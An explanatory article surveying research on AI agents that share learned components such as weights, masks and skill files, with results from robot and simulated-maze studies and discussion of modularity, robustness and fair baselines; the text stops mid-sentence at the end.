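# Sharing Learned Components Between AI Agents: Effects on Performance, Modularity and Robustness

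## What does it mean for AI agents to share learned components?

In machine learning, agents share learned components when one agent reuses something that another acquired through training or experience. The component may be an entire neural network, a small module that plugs into a network, or written instructions. The usual aim is to reduce the amount of practice the receiving agent needs, since practice is slow and expensive when the agent is a physical machine.

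If one robot arm has learned to open doors and a second has not, engineers could give the second arm recordings of the first arm's attempts to train on. They could also copy the first arm's entire neural network, or only the part that deals with doors. If a language model controls the second arm, they could also give the model written instructions for working a door handle.

In *Collective Robot Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Asynchronous Guided Policy Search*, Yahya, Li and colleagues (2016) tried something close to this with real robot arms. Four arms practised at the same time, each on its own door, and together trained one control network, so what one arm learned was available to the other three. The researchers then tested each arm 50 times on a door that none of the arms had practised on, and all four could open it in most of the positions tried.

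### The vocabulary

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to complete a task. It can be a robot, a character in a simulated world, or a language-model agent. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent as a system that has a language model at its core and works through a task by repeatedly observing, reasoning and acting.

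An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions. Yahya and colleagues write it as π_θ(u_t | x_t), the probability of each action u at time t given the state x of the robot and its surroundings. θ stands for the weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. For the door-opening arms, the policy took in camera images and joint readings and output torques for seven joints 20 times a second. If an engineer copies θ to another arm of the same build, that arm has the same policy.

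Agents can often share what they have learned without copying a whole network. Many systems keep one common network, the backbone, and store what is specific to a task in something much smaller, such as a mask or an adapter. A mask switches backbone weights on or off, so the same backbone can open doors with one mask and drawers with another. An adapter is a small set of weights added to a large model to specialise it, leaving the original weights unchanged. Both depend on the backbone they were trained with, so Nath, Peridis and colleagues (2025) gave every agent in MOSAIC, their mask-sharing system, an identical, frozen backbone (*Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems*).

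A skill file contains written instructions, sometimes with code, that a language-model agent loads for a particular kind of task. Zhou and colleagues define a skill as a triple (M, R, C), where M is the main instruction document, R the supporting resources such as scripts and templates, and C the conditions under which the agent should use the skill. For a door-opening skill, M might be a page on handles, R a script that measures a handle's height, and C "use when a closed door blocks the way".

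### What can be shared

| What the sender passes on | What the receiver must have in common with the sender | Can people inspect it? | Can people remove it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw experience (recorded observations, actions and results) | Similar sensors and commands, or a way to translate between them; the receiver still has to do the learning | Yes, record by record | The recordings, yes; their influence on weights already trained, only by retraining or special methods |
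| Whole weights | The same network design, with inputs and outputs that mean the same thing | Hardly by reading; mostly by testing behaviour | Only by going back to an earlier set of weights |
| Modules (masks, adapters) | The same backbone | Hard to read, but easy to test with the module in and out | Yes, until someone blends the module into other weights |
| Written skills | The ability to follow the text, and the tools that any code calls | Yes, though long code takes work to check | Yes, by deleting the file, though later skills may repeat its content |

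Raw experience is a borderline case of a learned component, since it holds the material for a skill and not yet the skill.

The importance of the "in common" column is clearest in robots. Yahya and colleagues assumed that their robots were physically similar or identical. Robots that differ may not share an action space, the set of commands that a controller accepts. For example, a controller that expects gripper positions cannot use a skill learned as joint velocities. *BooST* (2026), a method for moving skills between robots, learned from data from one make of arm and needed only five demonstrations to adapt to another. Two older methods failed the same test because they had tied their skills to the first arm's action space.

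The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) tuned a single policy on 6,000 demonstrations from one robot and 130 from another, then tested the second robot on four tasks for which that robot had no demonstrations. With a fully unified action space, the policy succeeded in 55.0% of trials. Two variants with weaker alignment succeeded in 7.5% and 12.5%.

Robots with very different bodies can share learned components, but the receiving robot usually needs some adaptation. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team ran two kinds of two-armed robot and a humanoid on one set of weights, and each performed some tasks that only another robot's data had covered. Yet in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, the company's July 2026 announcement of the successor system, Parada still wrote that moving skills between bodies "remains incredibly difficult".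 She reported that a new two-armed robot typically needs a few hours of adaptation and fewer than 200 examples.

*The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) surveys this remaining work, including matching commands to the new controller, making stable contact with objects and recovering from failures. Plans and descriptions work for many robots but don't specify the actual movements. Action skills specify more of the movement and depend more on the robot's body.

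Agents don't need matching weights to share written skills. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026), several language models controlled simulated robot arms and wrote up what they had learned as text and code. Without any skill, the model Kimi K3 eventually completed 48% of its runs. With one skill that a different model had written after practising the same task, it completed between 80% and 94%, depending on which of four models wrote it. The models shared an interface to the robot, without which the code would not have run.

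Skills are also easier to correct when something goes wrong. Zhou and colleagues note that people can open and revise a skill, whereas they call the knowledge in a model's weights static and opaque. But deleting a borrowed skill may not remove its advice. In Xie and colleagues' system, an agent reviews each session and then extends an old skill or writes a new one, so it could already have copied the advice into its own files.

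### Copies, synchronisation and messages

An agent can receive a component once or keep receiving new versions of it. After a one-time copy, the two agents' versions can diverge, because later changes to the original, whether corrections or new mistakes, do not reach the copy.

Continuing synchronisation ties the agents to a common version of a component. The door-opening arms worked this way during training, with a central server holding the current policy. The researchers describe the robots as sharing experience, but the machine at each arm kept its own recordings and sent the server only updates to the weights. Each arm kept practising while the common policy changed, so some of the learning used slightly outdated versions. In simulation, this made each round of training slightly less productive.

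Exchanging messages is different from sharing learned components. Parada describes robots of different types that communicate to finish a job together. If one arm reports that a door is locked, the other arm gains a fact about that door, but its policy does not change. A practical test is to cut the connection and try the receiver on a new door. If it can now do something it could not do before, it has received a component. For language-model agents the distinction is less clear, because a message that explains a procedure becomes a skill file as soon as the receiver saves it for later use.

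### Three meanings of modularity

Researchers use "modular" for at least three properties, and evidence for one of them often passes as evidence for another.

*Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) defines a modular system as one made of subsystems whose elements connect strongly with one another and weakly with the rest. This is structural modularity. The paper adds that the modules in a typical modular system are specialised, so that each does a particular job. This is functional modularity, which concerns what the parts do, however they connect. Engineers often mean instead that they can remove a part, replace it, or reuse it in another system, which Salatiello calls excluding, substituting and porting. Parts that allow these operations can be called "swappable".

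Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested whether dividing a network into structurally separate parts leads those parts to take on separate functions. They built a network from two densely connected halves of 100 neurons each and showed each half one handwritten digit. The network had to return the first digit if both were odd or both even, and the second digit otherwise. The halves could sensibly divide the work by each recognising its own digit and passing on a single bit to indicate whether it was odd or even. The researchers varied the number of connections between the halves from one in each direction to every possible one.

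The halves specialised only when they were almost separate. On two of the three measures, specialisation began to rise only when fewer than about 1% of the possible connections between them remained. The third measure rose earlier, but only slightly until around 11% remained. A network could therefore score fairly high on Q, a standard measure of structural modularity, while its halves did almost no separate work. The network is tiny and the task artificial, so these thresholds may not hold for large models, but one clear counterexample is enough to show that structural modularity does not guarantee specialised function. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) makes the same point about present-day networks, noting that separate modules may still hold redundant or entangled information.

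A part can be swappable without having either of the other properties. A mask can be transferred between agents as a unit but switch on weights scattered throughout the backbone. A skill file can cover doors, drawers and windows at once. Conversely, one half of Béna and Goodman's network may specialise perfectly in its digit but be useless when connected to a partner that never learned to interpret its signals.

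### Four meanings of robustness

Robustness claims are vague unless they specify the disturbance. The door-opening arms could face four kinds. Noise might blur the camera image or make the motors imprecise. The task might change to a new handle or a door that swings the other way. The group might lose an arm or the link to the server. The shared policy might be defective because of a bad training run or tampering.

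A different measure protects against each of these. Training with noisy images helps an arm ignore small errors in what it sees, but does not prepare it for an unfamiliar handle. Spare arms can take over from a broken one, but they don't help if the defect is in a policy that all the arms run.

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) offers the broadest evidence that robustness to one kind of disturbance does not carry over to another. It covers more than 82,000 experiments, with 13 types of disturbance, on teams of agents that handled objects, flew small drones, controlled traffic or regulated voltage. Teams that coped with noise in every agent's actions could still fail when noise affected a single agent's observations.

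The same study separates robustness from resilience, the ability to recover. Li and colleagues measure robustness as the expected total reward while a disturbance continues. To measure resilience, they start the agents in the disturbed state, stop the disturbance, and measure the expected total reward from there. They found policies with either quality but not the other. For example, a robot arm might push steadily despite a blurred image but never find the handle again after someone knocks it aside.

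Similarly, a system can be modular without being robust. Salatiello argues that sparse connections between modules help to contain local failures. In this argument, the protection comes from the sparse connections, so a part isn't protected just because it is easy to swap.

### What a fair comparison must hold equal

The baseline for judging sharing is the isolated learner, an agent that learns its task without input from other agents. Better results from agents that share are evidence that sharing helps only if they differ from the isolated learner in little else.

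Experience is the hardest thing to equalise. Yahya and colleagues compared their shared policy with one learned by a single robot on a single door. The single-robot policy failed on an unseen door, but it had also been trained on far less variety. A better control would be one arm that practises on all the training doors, for as many attempts as the four arms made in total. If that arm did as well as the shared policy, variety would explain the result, and the benefit of four robots would be that they collect varied experience faster.

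A group of agents that share learned components can be compared with a single learner in two ways. If each agent gets as much experience as the single learner, the comparison shows whether an agent gains from having peers. If the group divides that amount of experience among its members, the comparison tests whether the group learns more from the same practice than one learner would. Both comparisons are reasonable, and a method can do better than the single learner on the first and worse on the second.

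Training time can hide how much total practice the robots needed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates* (2016) reports that two robots learning together took about 2.5 hours, or roughly five robot-hours of practice, to learn to open a door, and then opened it in 20 out of 20 trials. In simulations by Yahya and colleagues, adding workers cut training time substantially but modestly increased the number of attempts needed.

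Comparisons must also match compute, including the compute used to make the component. Xie and colleagues rightly held the model settings, interfaces and time limits fixed within each comparison, but their running times cover only the evaluation runs, not the earlier exploration that produced the skill. The times therefore show how much a receiver saves once a skill exists. Whether there is a saving overall depends on how often agents reuse the skill.

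A larger group of agents has more chances of one lucky run, so a fair test compares ten sharing agents with ten isolated ones and uses the same statistic for both, whether the average or the best. To control for architecture, the cleanest baseline is the same system with communication switched off, which Nath and colleagues used. The Gemini Robotics Team made a weaker comparison, which it flagged as unfair because the older models had trained on less data and used a separate network for each robot body. It then compared versions of the new model trained on data from one robot or from several, which is much closer to a test of sharing.

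Hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, can also affect results. Li and colleagues found that they influenced results more than the choice of learning algorithm in 9 of their 18 tasks. A carefully tuned sharing method can outperform an isolated learner that uses default settings even if sharing contributes nothing.

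## Do agents that exchange learned modules do better than agents that learn alone?

Agents that exchange learned modules do better than agents that learn alone in most published tests. They gain most on tasks where an agent working alone would almost never find a reward by chance. In the clearest case, 28 simulated agents that exchanged masks earned 26.0 of a possible 28 points in total, compared with 9.6 when the same agents did the same tasks without communicating. The gains are much smaller where isolated learners already do well. Nearly all of the evidence comes from small simulated worlds and standard image collections.

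### A common stock of ingredients

*Multi-Agent Distributed Lifelong Learning for Collective Knowledge Acquisition* (Rostami, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes an early method called CoLLA. Several agents each learn a series of prediction tasks, such as judging from radar readings whether a patch of ground contains a landmine. An agent builds its model for each task by combining reusable components, written as θ = Ls, where θ is the model, L is the agent's set of components, and s is a list, mostly zeros, of how much of each component the task needs. After each task, neighbouring agents exchange their versions of L over several rounds and adjust them until they roughly agree. They don't share their data or their lists s.

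If the agents exchange nothing, CoLLA reduces to ELLA, an older single-agent method, so comparing the two isolates the effect of sharing. The researchers measured how much transfer from earlier tasks improved an agent's initial performance on a new one. When 19 agents predicted how people would rate computers, the improvement was 51.4% with sharing and 38.0% without. On the other three datasets, which had between two and six agents, sharing added only 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points. The datasets differ in too many ways to tell whether the number of agents explains the gap. Within a dataset, agents with more links to one another tended to learn faster.

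Sharing gave agents a head start, but the evidence that it also led to a better final result is weak. Rostami and colleagues write in one place that collaboration improves agents' final performance, and in another that CoLLA and ELLA end up performing equally well because they solve the same optimisation problem.

CoLLA's experiments used linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. Agents that act in a world usually need neural networks, and a neural network that trains on a new task tends to lose what it learned on earlier ones. Lifelong learning is the attempt to learn a series of tasks without that loss. In 2021 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme called Shared-Experience Lifelong Learning to study how lifelong learners could help one another.

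### Many agents against one

*Sharing Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Knowledge via Modulating Masks* (Nath, Peridis and colleagues, 2023), which received funding from that programme, describes L2D2-C, a group of agents that exchange masks. The agents use reinforcement learning, which means they try actions and adjust their policies according to the rewards that follow.

Every agent in L2D2-C starts with the same backbone, which has fixed random weights, and learns a separate mask for each task. When it begins a task, and periodically during training, it sends its peers the task's number and its own recent score. A peer replies only if it has seen that task before and scores at least 10% better. The agent then requests the best-scoring peer's mask and continues training from that mask. In one plotted run, an agent began tasks at about half of full performance because it had received partly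 trained masks, and then improved on them.

To measure progress, the researchers added an agent that neither learns nor answers requests. It collects masks from the others and runs through all the tasks. Its score therefore reflects the group's combined knowledge, which may be more than any one member can use alone.

In the larger of two experiments, a single agent and groups of four and twelve agents learned 16 tasks in the CT-graph, a branching maze in which each position is a 12 × 12-pixel image and only one end point carries a reward. Over five runs, the groups' speed-up over the single agent was mostly greater than the number of agents in the group for targets above about 30% of full performance. In the other experiment, which had only three tasks, all involving crossing a small grid, the speed-up was less than the number of agents. However, the group of twelve avoided dead ends in which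 the single agent and the group of four got stuck.

The researchers also tried groups of up to 32 agents, running each once. The table shows the runs with at least eight tasks, which they consider more representative. Times are percentages of the single agent's time to reach 95% of full performance, and the speed-ups are calculated from the published times.

| Group | Time to 50% performance, single agent | Time to 50% performance, group | Speed-up at 50% | Speed-up at 70% |
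|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 agents, 16 tasks | 55.2 | 18.8 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 8 agents, 8 tasks | 55.8 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 4.9 |
| 16 agents, 16 tasks | 57.5 | 4.5 | 12.8 | 8.9 |
| 32 agents, 32 tasks | 60.5 | 2.7 | 22.4 | 17.6 |

Larger groups were faster, but most of these speed-ups are smaller than the number of agents. This includes the group of four on 16 tasks, although that group did better in the five-run experiment. Each row is based on one run, so the differences could be partly luck.

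A group of agents uses more computation than one agent, which Nath and colleagues take into account. If T(n) is the time that n agents need to reach some level, their total practice is n × T(n). If T(n) = T(1)/n, the group uses as much practice as the single agent and finishes n times sooner. If the group takes longer than that, any time it saves requires extra computation. The 32 agents in the table reached 70% performance 17.6 times sooner than one agent, so they used about 1.8 times as much practice in total.

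Division of labour is enough to explain a speed-up near n, because the agents learn different tasks at the same time and then pool their masks. Masks suit this well because adding a new one leaves the old ones intact. A speed-up greater than n means that the group needed less practice in total than a single learner. Nath and colleagues suggest that this can happen when rewards are rare and many agents search in parallel. Once one agent has found the reward, the others can copy its mask instead of searching for themselves.

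T(n) may be all that matters to someone with several robots and a deadline. It is less useful for judging whether an agent gains from having peers, because L2D2-C's main comparison is between many agents and one. The tests of MOSAIC, which many of the same researchers built next, compare equal numbers of sharing and isolated agents.

### How a MOSAIC agent borrows from its peers

In L2D2-C, a peer could help only if it had encountered exactly the same task, and someone had to number the tasks so agents could recognise them. MOSAIC, which Nath and colleagues published in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, removes both requirements. In its experiments, each agent has a task that no other agent has and looks for peers whose tasks resemble its own.

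Each agent keeps a score for every weight in the frozen backbone, and its mask keeps only the weights whose scores are above zero. The resulting policy is π = Φ ⊙ g(φ), where Φ is the backbone weights, φ is the scores, g converts each score to one or zero, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Training changes only the scores. Because g jumps from zero to one, it has no useful gradient, so the training algorithm computes the gradient for the scores as if g left them unchanged.

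To find similar tasks, each agent computes a numerical summary of its own task, called a task embedding. It takes 128 samples of its experience, each consisting of what it observed, what it did and what reward it received. All agents share the same 50 reference points, chosen once at random. The agent gives each sample 1/128 of the total weight and distributes this weight so that each point receives 1/50 of the total, splitting samples between points where necessary. It chooses the distribution that minimizes the weighted sum of squared distances between samples and points. For each point, the agent records the weighted sum of the samples assigned to it, and these 50 records form the embedding. Because all agents use the same reference points, they can compare embeddings record by record without a central server to align them.

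Every ten rounds of training in the two experiments described below, an agent sends its embedding and its latest score to all its peers. They reply with their own embeddings and scores. The agent then requests a peer's mask only if the peer meets two criteria:

- The cosine similarity between the two embeddings is above 0.5. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.
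- The peer's score is higher than the agent's own.

Selecting masks by similarity alone would admit bad ones, because two barely trained agents can have similar embeddings even when their tasks differ. The score criterion filters out many of these masks.

The agent combines its own mask with those it receives by taking a weighted sum of their scores and applying the on-off step g to the result. The combined mask is g(βφ + β₁φ₁ + … + β_Kφ_K), where φ is the agent's own set of scores, φ₁ to φ_K are those of K peers, and the β weights add up to one. If r is the agent's latest performance on a scale from 0 to 1, its own mask starts with weight 0.5 + 0.5r, and each peer's mask starts with weight 0.5(1 − r)/K.

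With four peers, a struggling agent at r = 0.2 gives its own mask a weight of 0.6 and each borrowed mask 0.1. An agent at r = 0.9 gives its own mask 0.95 and each borrowed mask 0.0125. An agent that has earned nothing (r = 0) still gives its own mask a weight of 0.5.

The same peer scores can switch a backbone weight on for the struggling agent but leave it off for the successful one. Suppose that an agent's own score for the weight is −0.3, so its own mask switches the weight off, and that each of its four peers has a score of 0.8. For the struggling agent, the sum is 0.6 × (−0.3) + 4 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.14, which is above zero, so the peers switch the weight on. For the successful agent, the sum is 0.95 × (−0.3) + 4 × 0.0125 × 0.8 = −0.245, so the weight stays off.

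As the agent continues to practise its own task, training adjusts these initial weights through the β values, along with the agent's own scores, but leaves the borrowed scores fixed. The agent can thus reduce a useless mask's influence, but it can't subtract the mask, because every β stays positive. Before taking in the next batch of masks, the agent adds the current ones to its own scores in proportion to their weights and keeps only the result. This saves memory, since the agent never stores more than its own mask and one batch from its peers, but a borrowed mask can no longer be removed separately after it is merged.

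### What sharing added

The first test used 28 tasks in the CT-graph, with one agent for each task. The tasks came in four groups, each with its own set of images, and the mazes within a group ranged from two to eight branchings deep. Nath and colleagues ran every task with five random seeds, both with and without communication.

Agents that shared modules reached a total return of 26.0 and failed on two tasks on average, while agents that learned alone peaked at 9.6 and failed on 18. The sharing agents passed half of the maximum total return after 37 rounds of training, or 18,944 steps for each agent. The isolated agents never reached half.

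The objection about extra computation is much weaker here because both sets had 28 agents, and every agent had the same budget of 102,400 steps. The sharing agents used extra computation only for embeddings, messages and combining masks.

Agents could also find the right peers by comparing embeddings. Tasks with the same images had an average similarity of about 0.85, compared with about 0.40 for tasks with different images, so a threshold of 0.5 mostly separated the two groups.

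The second test, MiniHack MultiRoom, had 14 tasks. An agent had to pass through a row of rooms with closed doors to reach a goal, and it earned 1 point for arriving and lost 0.01 for each collision. The tasks had two to eight rooms in either of two sizes, and the layout changed at every attempt, so an agent couldn't succeed by memorising a route. The sharing agents reached a total of 9.04, compared with 3.96 for the isolated ones. Both sets began below zero because of collisions, and the sharing agents needed 25% fewer steps to reach zero.

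Sharing added less on a third benchmark, where isolated agents already earned 10.78 points and agents that shared earned 11.67.

### How easy tasks open up hard ones

The isolated agents in the CT-graph test solved the mazes of depth two and three and some of depth four, but none that were deeper. This is because an untrained agent finds the reward less often in deeper mazes.

Nath and colleagues give the chance of finding the reward by random action in a maze of depth eight as about 7.74 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 129 million. This equals 1/3¹⁷, the chance of making 17 correct choices in a row with three options each time. The published figure for depth three is 1/3⁷, so a maze of depth d appears to require 2d + 1 choices. By that formula, a random attempt succeeds about once in 243 tries at depth two, once in 20,000 at depth four and once in 177,000 at depth five. An agent with 102,400 steps gets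 at most that many attempts, so it can expect to find the reward many times in the shallowest mazes but will probably never find it at depth five.

Reinforcement learning can't begin without some reward. An agent that makes ten correct choices and one wrong one gets the same zero reward as an agent that goes wrong immediately, so it can't tell that it was close.

Borrowed masks improve these odds because the mazes in a group follow the same route. A mask that solves the depth-four maze makes the right choices along the opening stretch of the depth-five maze. If it gets that whole stretch right, the receiving agent has only two more choices to find, and about one in nine random attempts will get both right. The agent can then learn from the reward, and its mask can help the agent at depth six in the same way.

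The communicating agents solved the mazes in order from shallowest to deepest. Their final weights also fit the explanation. Within a group, masks from the easier mazes tended to carry the most weight, and in one case the depth-two mask had the largest influence on the agent at depth seven.

MOSAIC's agents develop a curriculum, a sequence of tasks from easy to hard, without anyone programming it. Agents with easy tasks improve first, so at the start only their scores are high enough for other agents to request their masks. In MiniHack, agents borrowed earliest and most often from peers whose tasks had only two or three rooms.

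But the CT-graph test suited this effect unusually well. The researchers built each group so that every maze extends the one before, with no steps skipped. If a group had contained only mazes of depth two and eight, the agent at depth eight could have reused the start of the route, but its odds of guessing the remaining 12 choices correctly would still have been about one in 530,000. MiniHack is better evidence that the effect extends beyond nested routes, since its agents shared behaviors rather than a path.

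The tests also lack a fairer comparison, with a single agent that works through all seven depths in order and reuses its own earlier masks. Each isolated agent had only one task, so the one at depth eight never practised on anything easier. A single agent that did might also solve the deepest maze, though it would need longer because it could not practise on all seven depths at once. Nath and colleagues describe how a MOSAIC agent could combine its own old masks with those of its peers, but their experiments give each agent only one task. The results therefore show that an agent with a hard task benefits from what others learned on easier ones, but not that a group is needed to get this benefit.

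### Modules compared with data and whole weights

Agents could exchange things other than masks, and *Distributed Continual Learning* (Le, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compared three options on the same tasks. The agents learned image-recognition tasks one after another and were tested on all the tasks they had met so far. The images were handwritten digits (MNIST), Japanese characters (KMNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) or photographs of 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100). In a "combined" setting, agents started on a mixture of the three simpler collections and then specialised in one of them.

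For data sharing, an agent usually asked its neighbours for examples similar to those it found hardest. On CIFAR-100, it asked for examples of the classes it was worst at. For whole-weight sharing, agents repeatedly averaged their networks' weights, using four variants of the method. For module sharing, each network consisted of small reusable parts. A sender estimated which of its parts would suit a neighbour's next task, in most settings by measuring how much the two tasks' labels overlapped. The neighbour then initialised a new part of its own from the one it received instead of from random numbers.

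The table shows the final average accuracy, in per cent, of agents with modular networks. For whole weights, it gives the best of the four variants.

| Images | No sharing | Data | Whole weights | Modules | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 70.04 | 71.86 | 71.82 | 76.77 | 77.05 |
| Combined | 88.58 | 89.03 | 88.47 | 89.65 | 90.31 |
| FashionMNIST | 92.80 | 93.56 | 93.08 | 93.28 | 94.10 |
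| KMNIST | 80.63 | 82.59 | 80.48 | 81.83 | 82.93 |
| MNIST | 93.47 | 94.60 | 93.93 | 94.08 | 94.57 |

Agents that shared modules finished ahead of isolated ones on every collection, but the gap was large only on CIFAR-100, the hardest. On FashionMNIST it was about as large as the measurement uncertainty. Module sharing also gave the fastest early learning on every collection, but data sharing eventually overtook it on the three easiest. This makes sense because new examples contain information that an agent could not have worked out for itself, while a borrowed module mainly saves it some training.

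On CIFAR-100, using modular networks helped about as much as sharing did. Le and colleagues also tested agents with ordinary networks, which don't divide into reusable parts. Without sharing, these agents reached 63.11%. Switching to modular networks added 6.9 points, and sharing modules added another 6.7. Comparing modular agents that share with ordinary agents that don't would therefore make the effect of sharing look about twice as large as it was.

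Le and colleagues also measured communication efficiency by dividing the gain in accuracy by how many numbers the agents exchanged. Among agents with modular networks, sharing modules was about 12 times as efficient as sharing data and about 46 times as efficient as sharing all of a network's weights. As with CoLLA, agents gained less when fewer of them were directly linked.

These tasks involve recognising images rather than acting in an environment, so they don't test whether borrowed modules can help an agent learn when rewards are rare. But the results make it less likely that the benefit of sharing modules is limited to masks or mazes.

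### What the agents had to have in common

Agents in L2D2-C and MOSAIC can exchange masks only if they have the same backbone. Nath and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit how many agents can share and hinder the development of more complex skills over time. Agents in a fleet built by several manufacturers, or by one manufacturer over several years, would probably not all have the same backbone.

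Le and colleagues criticise mask sharing on this point. Their own modules are self-contained, so in principle two agents can share a module if it fits into both their networks, even if everything else about the agents differs. However, their main comparisons are between agents with the same type of network. For L2D2-C, Nath and colleagues mention distillation as another option, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs. The receiver would then have to do more of the learning itself.

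The L2D2-C backbone is also random, so everything its agents know is in their masks. A large pretrained backbone may already contain much of what an agent needs, so an isolated agent would fail less often and might have less to gain from its peers. The MOSAIC researchers propose using adapters in place of masks for such models, but they haven't tested this, and a benefit measured on 12 × 12-pixel mazes is weak evidence of how much agents built on these models would gain from sharing.

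MOSAIC's agents must also measure success in the same way, because an agent requests a mask only from peers with higher scores. In the tests, every task gave at most one point. If one robot got 100 points for opening a door and another got one point for opening a drawer, the drawer robot would rate a mediocre door policy far above its own, and the door robot would probably never request a mask from the drawer robot. Nath and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest comparing normalised scores or task progress instead.

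## Is it better to choose what to share than to share everything?

Agents usually do better when they choose what to share than when they share everything, although few experiments compare the two directly. The clearest result comes from a simulated chase in which agents exchanged recorded experience. Compared with agents that shared nothing, agents that sent their peers only their most surprising experiences earned two and a half times as much reward, and agents that sent everything earned slightly less. The evidence is weaker for learned modules such as masks, because the tests of MOSAIC never removed all of its selection rules at once.

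Unstructured sharing has two drawbacks. The first is negative transfer, a loss of performance caused by reusing something learned elsewhere. For example, a robot arm learning to open doors may get worse at it after taking in a policy for stacking boxes. The second is that fast copying makes all the agents search in the same place. If every arm adopts the first grip that opens the door, no arm is left to discover a better one. Admitting only relevant components helps with negative transfer but not with fast copying, because the first grip is relevant.

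### What MOSAIC's selection rules add

A MOSAIC agent borrows a mask only from a peer whose task looks similar to its own and whose score is higher. The better the agent is already doing, the less weight it gives to borrowed masks. Nath and colleagues measured how much each rule matters by removing the rules one at a time and repeating the test on 28 maze tasks.

| Version | Total return (maximum 28) | Training rounds to reach half the maximum |
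|---|---|---|
| Full MOSAIC | 26.0 | 37 |
| Without the similarity rule | 20.1 | 76 |
| Without the performance rule | 25.6 | 71 |
| No communication | 9.6 | Never |

Removing the similarity rule did the most damage. Each agent had 27 peers, but only six of them had mazes with the same images. Suppose an agent has earned nothing so far and all 27 peers have scored higher. MOSAIC initially gives half the total weight to borrowed masks. With the similarity rule, the six relevant masks share that half. Without it, all 27 masks share it, so the 21 irrelevant ones have a combined weight of 0.39 and the six relevant ones only 0.11. Training can correct these weights, but that takes practice, and the next exchange resets them.

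The performance rule mainly affected how fast agents learned. Without it, they took about twice as long to reach half the maximum but finished at almost the same level as the full version. This fits the rule's purpose of keeping out barely trained masks, since few of those remain late in training.

In a third variant, agents always gave half of the total weight to the masks they borrowed. Even a successful agent gave up that half if a similar peer scored slightly higher. These agents ended up with about the same return as those in the full version, but their performance dropped sharply after each exchange and then recovered.

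How often agents exchange masks also affects their performance. Nath and colleagues tried exchanges every 1, 5, 10, 25 and 40 rounds, and agents that exchanged every 10 rounds finished with the highest return. When agents exchanged masks every round, new ones arrived before the agents could adjust to the previous ones. Agents missed chances to learn from one another when the gaps were long.

Choosing what to share clearly helped, but most of the benefit on these tasks came from exchanging masks at all. Agents without the similarity rule kept about 64% of the full version's gain over isolated agents. They still had the performance rule, so they weren't sharing everything. Nath and colleagues did not test agents that ignored both rules, which would be the proper comparison with unstructured sharing. They speculate, plausibly, that the similarity rule would matter more if a larger share of the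 tasks were unrelated.

The similarity rule doesn't need to be very precise. When the researchers computed task embeddings from fewer samples or fewer reference points, agents borrowed more masks from unrelated tasks, but their performance didn't change significantly. By the end of training, the agents had mostly learned to ignore these masks, giving them an average weight of at most 0.003, compared with about 0.04 for masks from related tasks.

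### Exchanging masks or training one network

Nath and colleagues also compared MOSAIC with systems that share much more. The test used 14 MiniGrid tasks, in which an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal. Walls block the way in seven tasks and lava in the other seven. Four rival systems each trained a central network on all the tasks together:

- MTPPO uses one network for every task and has no means of keeping the tasks from interfering with one another.
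- MDQN also shares most of its network but gives each task its own output layer.
- PCGrad+MoE divides part of the network into specialised "experts" and adjusts training updates that conflict.
- MOORE also uses experts, and trains them to represent different things.

The table gives each system's final return and the number of training rounds it needed to reach each of three fractions of the theoretical maximum. A dash means the system never reached that fraction.

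| System | Final return | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSAIC | 11.67 | 55 | 90 | 119 |
| MOSAIC without communication | 10.78 | 46 | 87 | 291 |
| MOORE | 8.83 | 13 | 24 | – |
| PCGrad+MoE | 6.66 | 24 | 54 | – |
| MTPPO | 4.64 | 48 | – | – |
| MDQN | 0.31 | – | – | – |

MOSAIC finished well ahead of the shared networks, but so did the same agents when they never communicated. Without communication, the agents led MOORE by 1.95 points, which is 69% of MOSAIC's 2.84-point lead. Against the other three systems, they achieved between 82% and 92% of MOSAIC's lead. Most of MOSAIC's advantage therefore can't come from choosing what to share. It more likely comes from giving each task its own mask, which stops training on one task from disrupting another. Nath and colleagues suggest that such interference held the shared networks back, though they did not measure it.

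The main benefit of exchanging masks was faster learning, but only later in training. Agents that exchanged masks were no faster than isolated agents to reach 25% or 50% of the maximum. They reached 75% in round 119, while isolated agents took until round 291. That is about 244,000 practice steps per agent instead of 596,000.

These results are evidence against putting all the tasks into one network, at least when there is time for a long training run. They don't show that choosing masks is better than accepting all of them, because no system in the table accepted them all. A direct test would keep a separate mask for each task and let every agent borrow from every peer.

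The MiniGrid test also raises a doubt about how well the rules identify relevant peers. Each wall task had a lava task with the same layout. The embeddings generally didn't rate these pairs as the most similar, though one might expect them to help each other most. Agents tended to borrow from simple tasks or from tasks that a peer had learned early. Nath and colleagues suggest that the performance rule partly explains this, since it favours whoever improves first. Agents may therefore overlook a peer that has a closely related task but starts slowly.

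### Sending only the surprising experiences

*Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren, 2023) compares selective sharing with sharing everything, for raw experience rather than learned components. In its method, SUPER, agents act together in the same game, but each trains its own network on its own store of past experiences. The only addition to ordinary training is that each agent copies a few of its new experiences into the stores of all the others.

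To choose them, an agent measures how far each experience differed from what it expected. Its network estimates Q(S, A), the total future reward from taking action A in situation S. Suppose that the action brings an immediate reward R and leads to a new situation S′. The size of the surprise, known as the temporal-difference error, is

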